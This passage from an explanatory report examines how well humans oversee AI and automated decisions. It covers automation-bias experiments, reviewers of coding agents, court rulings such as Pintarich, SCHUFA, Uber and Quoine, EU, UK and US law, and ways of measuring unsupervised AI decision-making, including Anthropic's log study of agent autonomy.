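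A likely explanation is that readers can examine and reject a mark on an image, but have no reason to look harder when the AI marks nothing. Their eye movements fit this, since they fixated slightly less often in the cases where the AI had missed a cancer. Planners who check only the orders that software flags as unusual would have the same weakness, because they would never see a bad order that the software did not flag.

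Expertise seems to protect reviewers, though how much is unclear. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans on which AI had marked harmless features as possible aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times. But in the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the images wrong after a wrong suggestion.

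Reviewers may also be less deferential to a machine than to a colleague. In many screening programmes, two people read each mammogram. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared second readers who followed a human with second readers who followed an AI. When the first reader was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that reader was the AI. Second readers corrected many of the AI's mistakes, but reading with the AI first was still less accurate overall, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because the AI raised more false alarms at the chosen cut-off.

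### Recruiters and bankers with their own preferences

For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they picked people who had done well.

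One group of professionals worked without AI advice. A second had advice from a "generic" AI, which used gender and nationality and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. A third had advice from a "fair" AI, which used neither. Both groups with AI advice knew which kind of AI they had.

Participants were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic one. Even when the AI rated one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

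The advice still affected who got the job or the loan. Professionals who worked alone slightly favoured women. Those advised by the fair AI did not show this preference, and those advised by the generic AI discriminated against women and Italians. The professionals' own preferences influenced their choices as much with AI as without it. In later interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness, and asked for guidance on when to overrule the AI.

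These reviewers clearly exercised judgement, but it did little to stop the discrimination that oversight was supposed to prevent. *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), a summary of the research by the Commission's EU Policy Lab, calls for less reliance on individual overseers. It recommends that organisations combine fairer software with training, clear rules on overruling and continuous monitoring of outcomes.

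### People supervising agents

A person who reviews an agent's work has to check a whole piece of work instead of a single recommendation. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the automatic checks did not detect. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

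Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of the 71 tasks with a recorded result, or 39%. After 79% of the failures they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Most had made some effort. In 65 of the 71 tasks they did more than run the required checks, but many of the extra checks could not have revealed the mistake:

- In 40 tasks, they examined a risk connected with the task's requirements.
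- In 35 of those, they produced evidence that could expose the defect.
- In 30, they recognised what the evidence meant.
- In 26, they fixed the defect. They fixed two more by other routes.

One task was to calculate a customer's balance, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would reveal the error, because the balance should then be zero. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work probably would not. Thinking of the refund test takes some understanding of what could go wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

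Review improved after feedback. Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the other three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. In the second round, their checks revealed more and they understood the results better, although they didn't check more often. Practice may explain part of the gain.

A clearer display may make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested a new display for people checking the work of an agent that uses a web browser. The display listed each task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Twelve people judged whether the agent's answers were correct. Their accuracy was similar with the new display (77%) and the old one (73%), though when they correctly spotted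 an error, they took an average of 230 seconds with the new display and 271 with the old one. When they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old one. These figures are rough because the study was so small.

### Whether oversight rules do harm

In 2022 the policy scholar Ben Green argued that rules requiring human oversight of government algorithms can be worse than useless. In his view, such rules work only if people can oversee algorithms effectively, and the evidence does not support that assumption. The rules therefore offer little protection, but they reassure the public and so help to legitimise flawed systems. In a passage that Wilson and colleagues quote, Green says they create "a loophole that allows agencies to adopt flawed algorithms" and avoid accountability for the harm. When something goes wrong, the agency can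 blame the official who approved the decision.

Wilson and colleagues extend the criticism to companies and researchers. They use the term "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, for mentioning a "human in the loop" mainly to make a system look good. They advise readers to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has evidence of it. They cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, in which people and AI together did significantly worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Combining them reduced performance where the AI was better than the people, but helped where it wasn't. Comparing a team with its better member is a demanding test, because the team can fall short of that member and still outperform the people who did the job before.

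Others reply that review often fails because organisations design the reviewer's job badly. In workshops, Faas and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of two exercises with 41 answers each, which left less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check everything, and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline marks and the AI's known weaknesses. Faas and colleagues used such findings to write 12 design considerations, meant to give overseers a clear role, an understanding of the AI and a meaningful part in the work. The workshops did not test whether applying these considerations helps people catch more errors.

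Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, accept much of the criticism and add that supervising automation weakens the skills that supervision requires. People who approve many requests in a row develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying attention, and people who no longer do a task themselves become worse at spotting mistakes in it. But Mitchell et al. conclude that developers and employers should support reviewers better. Developers could deliberately slow users down at important moments, and employers could rotate reviewers, train them to recognise fatigue and give them work that keeps up their skills.

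Green's argument is strongest against rules that require a reviewer but no evidence that the reviewer catches mistakes. Some of the experiments show that review can work, and his argument doesn't rule that out. Green proposed that agencies should have to produce evidence for their form of oversight before adopting an algorithm, a requirement that supporters of better-designed review could accept.

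### Signs of real review

Time per case is the easiest sign of review to measure. Nobody can read a long medical file in ten seconds, so a very short time is good evidence that no review took place. This matters in disputes over insurers' rapid claim reviews. A longer time is less conclusive. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Counting clicks and keystrokes would be misleading, because people who caught the defect spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

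The rate of overruling is harder to interpret. A reviewer who never overrules anything may not be looking, or the system may hardly ever be wrong. Suppose that each case has two possible outcomes and that the system recommends the wrong one in a share *e* of cases. If the reviewer overrules a share *c* of the wrong recommendations and a share *f* of the right ones, then

rate of overruling = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

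share of final outcomes that are wrong = *e* − *ec* + (1 − *e*)*f*

Human review reduces the number of errors only if reviewers are right more than half the time when they overrule the AI system.

For example, take 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. One reviewer overrules 30 of the wrong ones and 19 of the 950 right ones. That is 49 overrulings, and the errors fall from 50 to 39. A second reviewer also overrules 49 recommendations but picks them at random. Only two or three of these will have been wrong, so the errors rise to about 94. The rate of overruling is 4.9% in both cases. (The calculation treats all errors as equally bad. If missing a cancer is much worse than a false alarm, review can be worthwhile even when most overrulings are mistaken.)

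The accuracy of the overrulings is thus the most informative sign, and often the hardest to obtain. A lender finds out whether a loan it granted was repaid, but never whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. To address this, an organisation can have independent experts judge a random sample of cases again, including cases where the reviewer agreed with the system. It can also mix in cases with known errors, as the experimenters did, and count how many the reviewer catches. In the Medicare trial, it would be useful to know how long clinicians spend on each refusal the AI proposes, how often they reverse it, and how often independent doctors who see the same file agree with them.

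## How the law tells an automated decision from a human one

Courts usually have a letter or a refusal, a company's account of its procedures, and a person who objects to the result. They seldom have figures on how often a reviewer catches mistakes. From this evidence, they have to work out whether there was a decision at all and whether a human was really involved in it. The answers determine, for example, whether a tax office must honour a letter or a credit agency must explain a score.

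### A letter with no conclusion behind it

In 2014 an Australian taxpayer, Joseph Pintarich, owed the tax office about A$1.16 million, of which roughly A$335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to cancel the interest. The official handling the request spoke to both men, typed some details into a system that generates standard letters, and had the letter sent without reading it. In the letter, the office agreed to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, "inclusive of" estimated interest. Pintarich relied on the letter, borrowed the money from a bank and paid on time. The office later said it had never cancelled the rest of the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to cancel only a very small part.

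In the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the letter naturally meant that the lump sum would settle the whole debt, but two of them held that the office had made no decision about the interest. They relied on an earlier judge's description of a decision, which AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) breaks into a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of that conclusion. The letter provided the outward expression, but the mental process was missing because the official had reached no conclusion on the interest (he wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to cancel so much) and nobody else had considered it.

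Justice Kerr dissented. He argued that if an official dictates a letter, gets it back with a mistake in it and signs it unread, the office cannot later disown it as "not a decision". He would have asked whether the official was following the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would regard the result as a decision. He also thought the majority's test was becoming outdated. Several Australian departments already relied on automated systems for bulk decisions, with humans involved only on review, and one statute on business names expressly allowed computer programs to make decisions that stand as the agency's own. "The legal conception of what constitutes a decision cannot be static," he wrote. The majority accepted that the outcome might seem unfair but thought such cases "unlikely to arise very often", which Kerr doubted.

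*Pintarich* is weaker authority on AI than it first appears. The computer only filled in a template, without evaluating anything, and the dispute arose because the printed words differed from what an official had meant. The majority also conceded that their description of a decision may not suit every legal question. They distinguished an earlier case in which a council, by granting one organisation a permit for beach polo, had refused a rival's application for the same beach and day, even if nobody had considered refusing it.

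Applied literally, though, the majority's test might leave a taxpayer with no decision to challenge if a tax computer rejected a request and no official looked at it, because nobody would have reached a conclusion. Legislators can prevent this by treating the computer's output as the agency's decision, as the business names statute does.

### A score that counts as a decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, took almost the opposite approach and looked at effects in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), better known as the SCHUFA case. The case began when a lender in Germany refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a private company that estimates how likely people are to repay. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her. It gave her the score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy and would not reveal which facts it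 used or how much each one counted. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

The case turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The CJEU split this into three conditions and found that SCHUFA's scoring met them all:

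1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the judges read it broadly enough to cover the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must be based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software produced the score automatically.
3. The effect must be legal or similarly significant. The German court had found that when a consumer's score was too low, the bank refused the loan in almost all cases.

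Producing a score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA argued that its clients made the actual decisions, but the judges found a decision at an earlier step, the automated calculation of the score.

Their main reason was practical. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic behind it. If the score had counted only as preparation, the credit agency would have owed no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the bank could not have given one because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

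A score isn't a choice between options, so it isn't a decision even in Moor's narrow sense. The CJEU included scores in its reading of "decision" so that companies couldn't escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them. It wasn't proposing a rival theory of deciding, and it didn't need a view on whether SCHUFA's software weighs evidence as a person does.

An agency's legal position therefore depends on its clients' habits. The same score may be a decision when the bank receiving it nearly always follows it, but only information when the bank's officers often depart from it. The judgment sets no percentage for how often a bank must follow a score before it counts as a decision. Recruiters and bankers in the European Commission's experiment followed the AI's clear preferences barely more often than chance, so it would be hard to say that its advice played the "determining role" the judges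 described. A bank that refuses almost everyone below a given score is at the other extreme. Many lenders fall in between, and nobody outside them has measured how much they rely on scores.

### What an explanation must contain

In February 2025 the CJEU ruled on how much a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract, relying on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Dun & Bradstreet then gave her information that suggested her credit was very good.

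The judges held that she was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, since an ordinary person could not understand them. The judges suggested it might be enough to tell her how much different data would have changed the result. For example, a lender could tell an applicant that with one fewer missed payment, their estimated risk would have been 9% instead of 12% and they would have received the loan. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to let the person understand and challenge the decision.

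A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the information to a regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interest against the applicant's. The CJEU rejected an Austrian provision that generally put the trade secret first.

The words "actually applied" could be a hard requirement to meet with language models, because their stated reasons may not match what produced the outcome. A lender that only passed on a model's stated reasons for a refusal might not meet the standard. Rerunning the system with altered details would produce the kind of explanation the judges had in mind.

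### What the reviewers at Uber had done

SCHUFA's software worked alone, so the judges had no human reviewer to assess. When software and reviewer belong to the same company, the dispute is usually about the word "solely". *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) summarises guidelines from the EU's data-protection authorities, revised in 2018, which say that human intervention must be more than symbolic and must come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. Lecture slides by Zwenne (2022) quote the guidelines' example of software that produces a recommendation about a person. If someone reviews the recommendation and considers other factors when making the final decision, the decision is not solely automated.

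Dutch courts applied this standard to four drivers whose accounts the ride-hailing company Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber's software flagged suspicious activity using dozens of rules. According to Uber, employees in a specialist team then investigated, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account. In 2021 a district court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's description. The law firm De Clercq reports that the court considered the procedure "meaningful human intervention" and dismissed the claim.

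The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned that finding in April 2023 for three of the four drivers. It asked what the employees had done in these particular cases and found that their reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (quoted in Turner, 2023). According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber had not shown how the employees influenced the outcome, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them give their side. The employees had worked remotely from an office in Kraków, and TaxiPoint reports that Uber had not made their qualifications clear.

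The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed that driver before closing the account. The court thought the interview made real human intervention sufficiently plausible.

All four drivers dealt with the same company, software and written procedure, so the procedure alone could not determine whether a decision was automated. The court's approach is close to testing whether a reviewer would have decided differently if the recommendation had been wrong, but an interview is imperfect evidence of that. A reviewer can interview a driver after making up their mind, and a careful reviewer may clear a driver after reading only the file. The interview did show that someone at Uber had an opportunity to learn something that was not available to the software.

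In linked cases decided on the same day, drivers for Uber and a rival, Ola Cabs, sought information about the software that matched them with passengers, set fares and estimated how likely they were to be committing fraud. The court largely granted their requests, ruling that trade secrecy did not justify withholding everything. The companies had to disclose the factors the software considered and, in aggregate, how much weight each carried. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions. Metikoš criticises the limit because an algorithm can play a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes, and notes that Austria's regulator had earlier granted such a request even though the decision was not fully automated. Eight months after the Uber and Ola rulings, the SCHUFA judgment partly addressed this problem by allowing an influential score to count as a decision in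 its own right.

In October 2023 the court found that Uber had failed to comply with its ruling, according to Eurofound, an EU agency. In August 2026 the Dutch data-protection authority fined Uber €824.99 million over other automated deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French regulator that worked on the case, lists temporary deactivations for suspected fraud and both temporary and permanent ones for low customer ratings. It refers to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber denies that it automated permanent deactivations and will appeal, Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*.

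In a Dutch collective claim, the foundation WIE International argues that Uber also breaks Article 22 when its software sets the pay for each ride and chooses which driver is offered it. The software makes these decisions many times a day, unlike the one-time decision to close a driver's account, and no company could have two employees discuss each of them. If the foundation wins, Uber would therefore find it much harder to comply by adding reviewers than it would for account closures.

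### Bans, safeguards and design rules

Article 22 in principle prohibits solely automated decisions with significant effects, and the CJEU held that the prohibition applies even if the person affected never invokes it. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still obtain human intervention, put their point of view and contest the outcome. Human involvement can therefore take a decision outside Article 22 if it comes before the decision takes effect, or serve as a remedy after an automated decision.

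Other laws define the human's part in similar terms but attach different consequences to its absence.

| Law | What the human must do | What follows if no human does it |
|---|---|---|
| EU: GDPR, Article 22 | Have the authority and competence to change the outcome, and consider other factors | The decision is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies |
| UK: Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Be meaningfully involved in taking the decision | The decision is usually lawful, but the person can have a human intervene and can contest it |
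| California: rules on automated decision-making technology | Know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision | The business must give notice, explain its use of the technology on request and usually offer a way to opt out |
| EU: AI Act, Article 14 | Be able to understand, override and stop a high-risk system | The system does not meet the legal requirements for its design |

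The UK provisions, which came into force in February 2026, replaced a general prohibition inherited from the EU with a general permission, subject to safeguards. Strict limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Under the Act, anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. Ministers can also make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK regulator, has long advised that reviewers must weigh up and interpret a recommendation, not apply it routinely, and must have the authority and competence to go against it.

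The change may weaken one incentive that Green criticised. Under a prohibition, a company can gain a great deal by adding a nominal reviewer, because the reviewer's presence might make an unlawful decision lawful. A British lender has less reason to pretend, since it can usually admit that software decides and offer the safeguards. But more people will have their cases decided by software first and will have to ask for a human afterwards, which many may never do.

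California's rules took effect in January 2026, but businesses that already use the technology for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply. The rules cover decisions in areas such as lending, housing, education, work and health care, though much of the data that banks hold is exempt because a federal privacy law already governs it. They apply only when technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses its output to make a decision without the human involvement described in the table. An earlier draft also covered technology that was a key factor in a human's decision. Without that wording, the software falls outside the rules if a loan officer analyses its score along with the rest of the file, even if the score is the deciding factor. Under SCHUFA, a European court could still find an automated decision in the same case if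 the lender's refusals nearly always followed the score.

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include most software that scores individuals' creditworthiness. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety laws already regulate.

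Article 14 does more to make oversight possible than to ensure it happens. Even if the maker supplies a clear display and an override button, a tired loan officer can still approve everything. Article 22 has a different gap, because it protects only individuals. If a stock-ordering system sends thousands of orders a day without review, the GDPR does not require anyone to check them, because they are not decisions about a person. Neither law has a general rule that a human must review whatever software decides.

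### Whose state of mind counts in a contract

One firm's software can send an order to another's without anyone at either company looking at it. But the outcome of a contract dispute sometimes depends on what a party knew. In English law and the systems derived from it, for instance, a contract may fail if one side made a fundamental mistake and the other side knew it. When two programs make the contract, a court has to decide whose knowledge to examine.

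Singapore's Court of Appeal faced this problem in 2020 in *Quoine v B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it using its own software. In April 2017 Quoine's staff failed to update some of the exchange's systems after changing passwords, and the exchange stopped receiving outside prices. Most of the usual orders disappeared. The exchange's software then began closing the positions of two customers who had traded with borrowed money, which meant buying ether at whatever price was on offer. B2C2's program was offering ether at a fallback price that its programmer had set for times when market data ran short. The customers paid about 10 bitcoin for each ether, roughly 250 times the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin. Quoine's staff discovered the trades the next day and reversed them, and B2C2 sued.

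Quoine argued that the customers had mistakenly believed they were trading at close to the market price. Four of the five judges held that the programs had no knowledge to examine. They were deterministic and did only what they were programmed to do, so the relevant state of mind was that of the person who had written B2C2's program. The majority asked whether he had known, or had deliberately ignored the possibility, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and had meant to profit from the mistake. They found that he had not. He had set the price mainly to protect B2C2 if its data failed. The contracts therefore stood, and Quoine had broken its agreement with B2C2 by reversing them.

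The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let the trades be undone. He thought the court should ask how an honest and reasonable trader would have reacted on learning of them, and he believed any such trader would at once have recognised a serious error. In his view, B2C2 should not be better off because no human was watching at the time.

The majority's approach suits software whose programmer chose the price. It is harder to apply to a learned system that arrives at its own prices after training on a reward, because the people who built it made only rule-setting decisions and may never have considered a price of 10 bitcoin. This is true even if the system always produces the same price in the same conditions. A court that followed the majority might look at what the builders knew when they chose the reward and the trading limits, and whether they had seen the system exploit other traders'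 errors in tests. Mance's question would not require that inquiry, because it concerns a hypothetical trader and the trades themselves.

Under US law, a contract can exist even if no human reviewed it. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law adopted by every state except New York, lets the "electronic agents" of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" the agents' actions or the resulting terms. An electronic agent is a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to one without review by an individual. A federal statute similarly prevents courts from rejecting a contract merely because electronic agents formed it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person who would be bound.

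The official commentary on the American model law describes an "electronic agent" as a tool of whoever uses it, and finds the intention that a contract requires in the programming and use of the machine. The rule therefore doesn't require the program itself to intend anything. The court rulings didn't look for a mental process in the software either. The majority in *Pintarich* required a mental process but looked for it only in officials, the CJEU in *SCHUFA* found an automated decision without looking for one, and the judges in Singapore traced knowledge back to a programmer. Neither *SCHUFA* nor *Pintarich* therefore settles the philosophical question of whether software can decide.

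The American rule will matter more to shoppers if purchasing agents begin to pay without asking. At present the user approves each purchase, so their agreement is clear. Suppose a user authorises an agent to spend up to £200 a month on household goods, and it orders enough descaler for 40 kettles. Under a rule like the American one, the seller could hold the user to the order even though no human on either side had seen it. The user would have to rely on the shop's returns policy, consumer law, the doctrine of mistake or a claim against the agent's provider.

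## How to measure unsupervised decision-making

Courts settle one dispute at a time, but the claim that AI systems decide without oversight across whole industries is about how many cases nobody looks at. Anyone who puts a figure on that has to choose four things:

- a unit, such as firms, AI systems, decisions, money or people affected
- a definition of autonomy
- a rule for which kinds of human involvement count
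- a source, such as companies' own reports, logs, public registers or audits

### One lender, five figures

Suppose a lender runs 20 AI systems, only one of which decides any cases without human review. The lender receives 1,000,000 loan applications in a year. That system decides 900,000 of them itself, for loans averaging £2,000. It refers the other 100,000, for loans averaging £50,000, to staff, who follow its advice 97% of the time.

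| Unit | Settled by software alone | Total | Unsupervised share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with at least one such system | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| AI systems | 1 | 20 | 5% |
| Decisions | 900,000 | 1,000,000 | 90% |
| Money applied for | £1.8 billion | £6.8 billion | 26% |
| Decisions, counting followed advice as the software's | 997,000 | 1,000,000 | 99.7% |

All five figures are correct. A consumer group that wants to know how many applications go unread should use the 90% figure. A regulator worried about reckless lending should look at the amount of money lent, because staff handle almost three-quarters of it. An inspector can use the 5% figure to work out how many systems to examine, but it has little other use.

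The share of people affected can also differ. If each small borrower applied three times in the year and each large borrower once, the software would have decided applications for 300,000 of 400,000 people, or 75%. The gap between the number of decisions and the number of people can be much wider in health care, where a device that adjusts a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day about one patient.

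The last row of the table counts cases as unsupervised when staff followed the advice, but careful reviewers would also follow advice that is usually right. Counting every referred case as supervised overstates supervision if some officers never open the file. The true figure lies between these two counts and depends on how many referred cases staff judged themselves.

For this lender, the unsupervised share of decisions ranges only from 90% to 99.7%, depending on the rule. The unsupervised share of money ranges from 26% to about 98%, assuming that staff follow advice on the largest loans as often as on the others. If computer records showed that officers never opened 40,000 of the referred files, the unsupervised share would be 94% of decisions and about 56% of the money. Whether officers actually review the referred files therefore affects the share of money much more than the share of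 decisions.

Counting AI systems also requires a definition of AI. The White House Office of Management and Budget's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) excludes software that only follows human-defined rules. If the lender's automatic approvals come from rules that programmers wrote by hand, a count using this definition would leave out all 900,000 decisions. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) includes hand-coded systems because some widely cited papers call them AI. Its other four types are glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic systems. In its sample of highly cited research on government, 41% of papers drew broader conclusions than the system studied could support. For example, a figure for hand-coded benefit rules is weak evidence about language-model agents.

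### Rival definitions of autonomy

Feng and colleagues measure autonomy by the extent to which an agent works without its user. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines autonomy as the most complex work an agent can reliably do without help. Its method is to group tasks by complexity, calculate the agent's success rate in each group, and find the highest complexity at which that rate exceeds a chosen threshold. If an agent succeeds at 95% of level-1 tasks, 85% of level-2 tasks and 60% of level-3 tasks, and the threshold is 80%, its autonomy level is 2.

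This second definition measures what an agent could do alone, even if the organization using it has someone approve every step. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) calls benchmark performance "capability" and reserves "autonomy" for independence from the user. Only that independence is relevant to whether anyone oversees a system. Rising benchmark scores are not evidence that oversight has fallen, although they may tempt people to reduce it.

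Even researchers who agree to measure independence have to decide how to count an agent's questions. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) uses a language model to score agents' independence from 1 to 5, and does not deduct points for questions about essential information that the agent could not have known. An agent that asks for a delivery address and does everything else alone can therefore score 5, although a simple count of contacts with people would record human involvement in the task.

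*Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on language-model agents in molecular science, suggests reporting a rate of mandatory human intervention:

*R* = number of mandatory human gates / number of consequential decisions

A gate is a point that the work cannot pass without a person. If each application to the hypothetical lender is one decision and each referral is one gate, *R* is 100,000/1,000,000, or 10%. If an analyst instead counts three decisions per application, on identity, affordability and price, *R* falls to about 3.3%, though the staff are doing the same work. The formula is useful for comparing systems only if analysts divide each system's work into decisions in the same way.

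### What each source can reveal

Surveys are the cheapest source, and researchers have used them to study financial firms. If asked whether AI makes decisions without human involvement, a manager at the lender might say no, thinking of the large loans that staff handle, or yes, thinking of the small ones. Either way, the results would show a single answer for the whole firm.

Logs can show the number of cases and the time of each approval, but they usually cannot show whether the approver had read anything. A company also has to agree to release them.

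Researchers can also read a system's code. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, proposed scoring the software that runs an agent by its potential impact and the oversight built into it, and tried the method on applications made with AutoGen, a framework for building agents. Inspectors can do this before a system goes into use. They can see whether the code includes an approval step, but not how often the system reaches it or what the approver does there.

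Auditors can take a random sample of cases and find out what happened in each. A sample of 1,000 of the lender's applications is enough to estimate the unsupervised share of decisions to within about two percentage points, 19 times out of 20. Getting access to the files is harder than sampling them.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) covers 30 agents, counting each product once. Six of them, all platforms on which businesses build their own agents, can start work when an email arrives or a database changes and finish without human involvement. Twenty of the 30 have a documented way to pause or stop the agent. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only tell users when they reach a limit. These figures describe what buyers can do with the products. A platform with ten customers counts as much as one with ten million, and a customer may add approvals that the platform does not require.

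### What Anthropic's logs show

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), the best-documented study of logs, defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. This test is much looser than those of Dennett or Kenton and colleagues, since it does not depend on whether the system has a goal. But anyone with the logs can apply it, because they record every tool call, which is a single command from the model to one of its tools.

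The researchers took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. They had Claude label each call based on its context. By these labels, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way, and about 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a required approval. In the same sample, 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer.

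Humans were involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in 67% on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run). Anthropic suggests that approving each step of a long task becomes impractical, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

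The study found evidence of that freedom in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where researchers can follow a whole session. By default, users must approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while those with around 750 did so in more than 40%. The study also measured how often users interrupted the agent during a turn, which is the period from when the agent starts working until it stops. Experienced users did so in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

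Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the interruptions are weak evidence of supervision. The most common reason for them, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user had simply received enough help. Anthropic also acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. An interruption shows that someone was paying attention at that moment, but a turn without one could mean either that the user was watching and satisfied or that they weren't watching at all.

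Long periods of unattended work were rare but growing. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Turn length is an imperfect measure of autonomy because a faster model doing the same work would seem less autonomous.

### How far the 73% can be trusted

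Two errors affect the 73% estimate of human involvement, in opposite directions. When Anthropic's staff checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human who wasn't there. One cause is that a log can contain the words of someone who isn't directing anything, such as a user whose message is being checked for abuse by software. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. However, the 73% is an upper bound only on the involvement visible in the logs, because the researchers could not see what customers did with the results. If a bank's AI agent drafted a refusal through the API and an officer reviewed it the next day in another program, the call could count as unsupervised.

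The measured level of oversight also depends on whether calls or agents are counted. If one agent made 500 file edits while a person watched, and another made a single payment with nobody watching, each action would count as one call. A human would then be in the loop for 99.8% of calls but only half of the agents. Anthropic warns that its sample overrepresents work with many steps, such as programming.

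The headline figures also don't show how many irreversible actions were taken without human involvement. The 0.8% of calls that were irreversible amounts to about 8,000. If human involvement was as common among these as among other calls, roughly 2,200 had no visible human involvement, but the true number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000.

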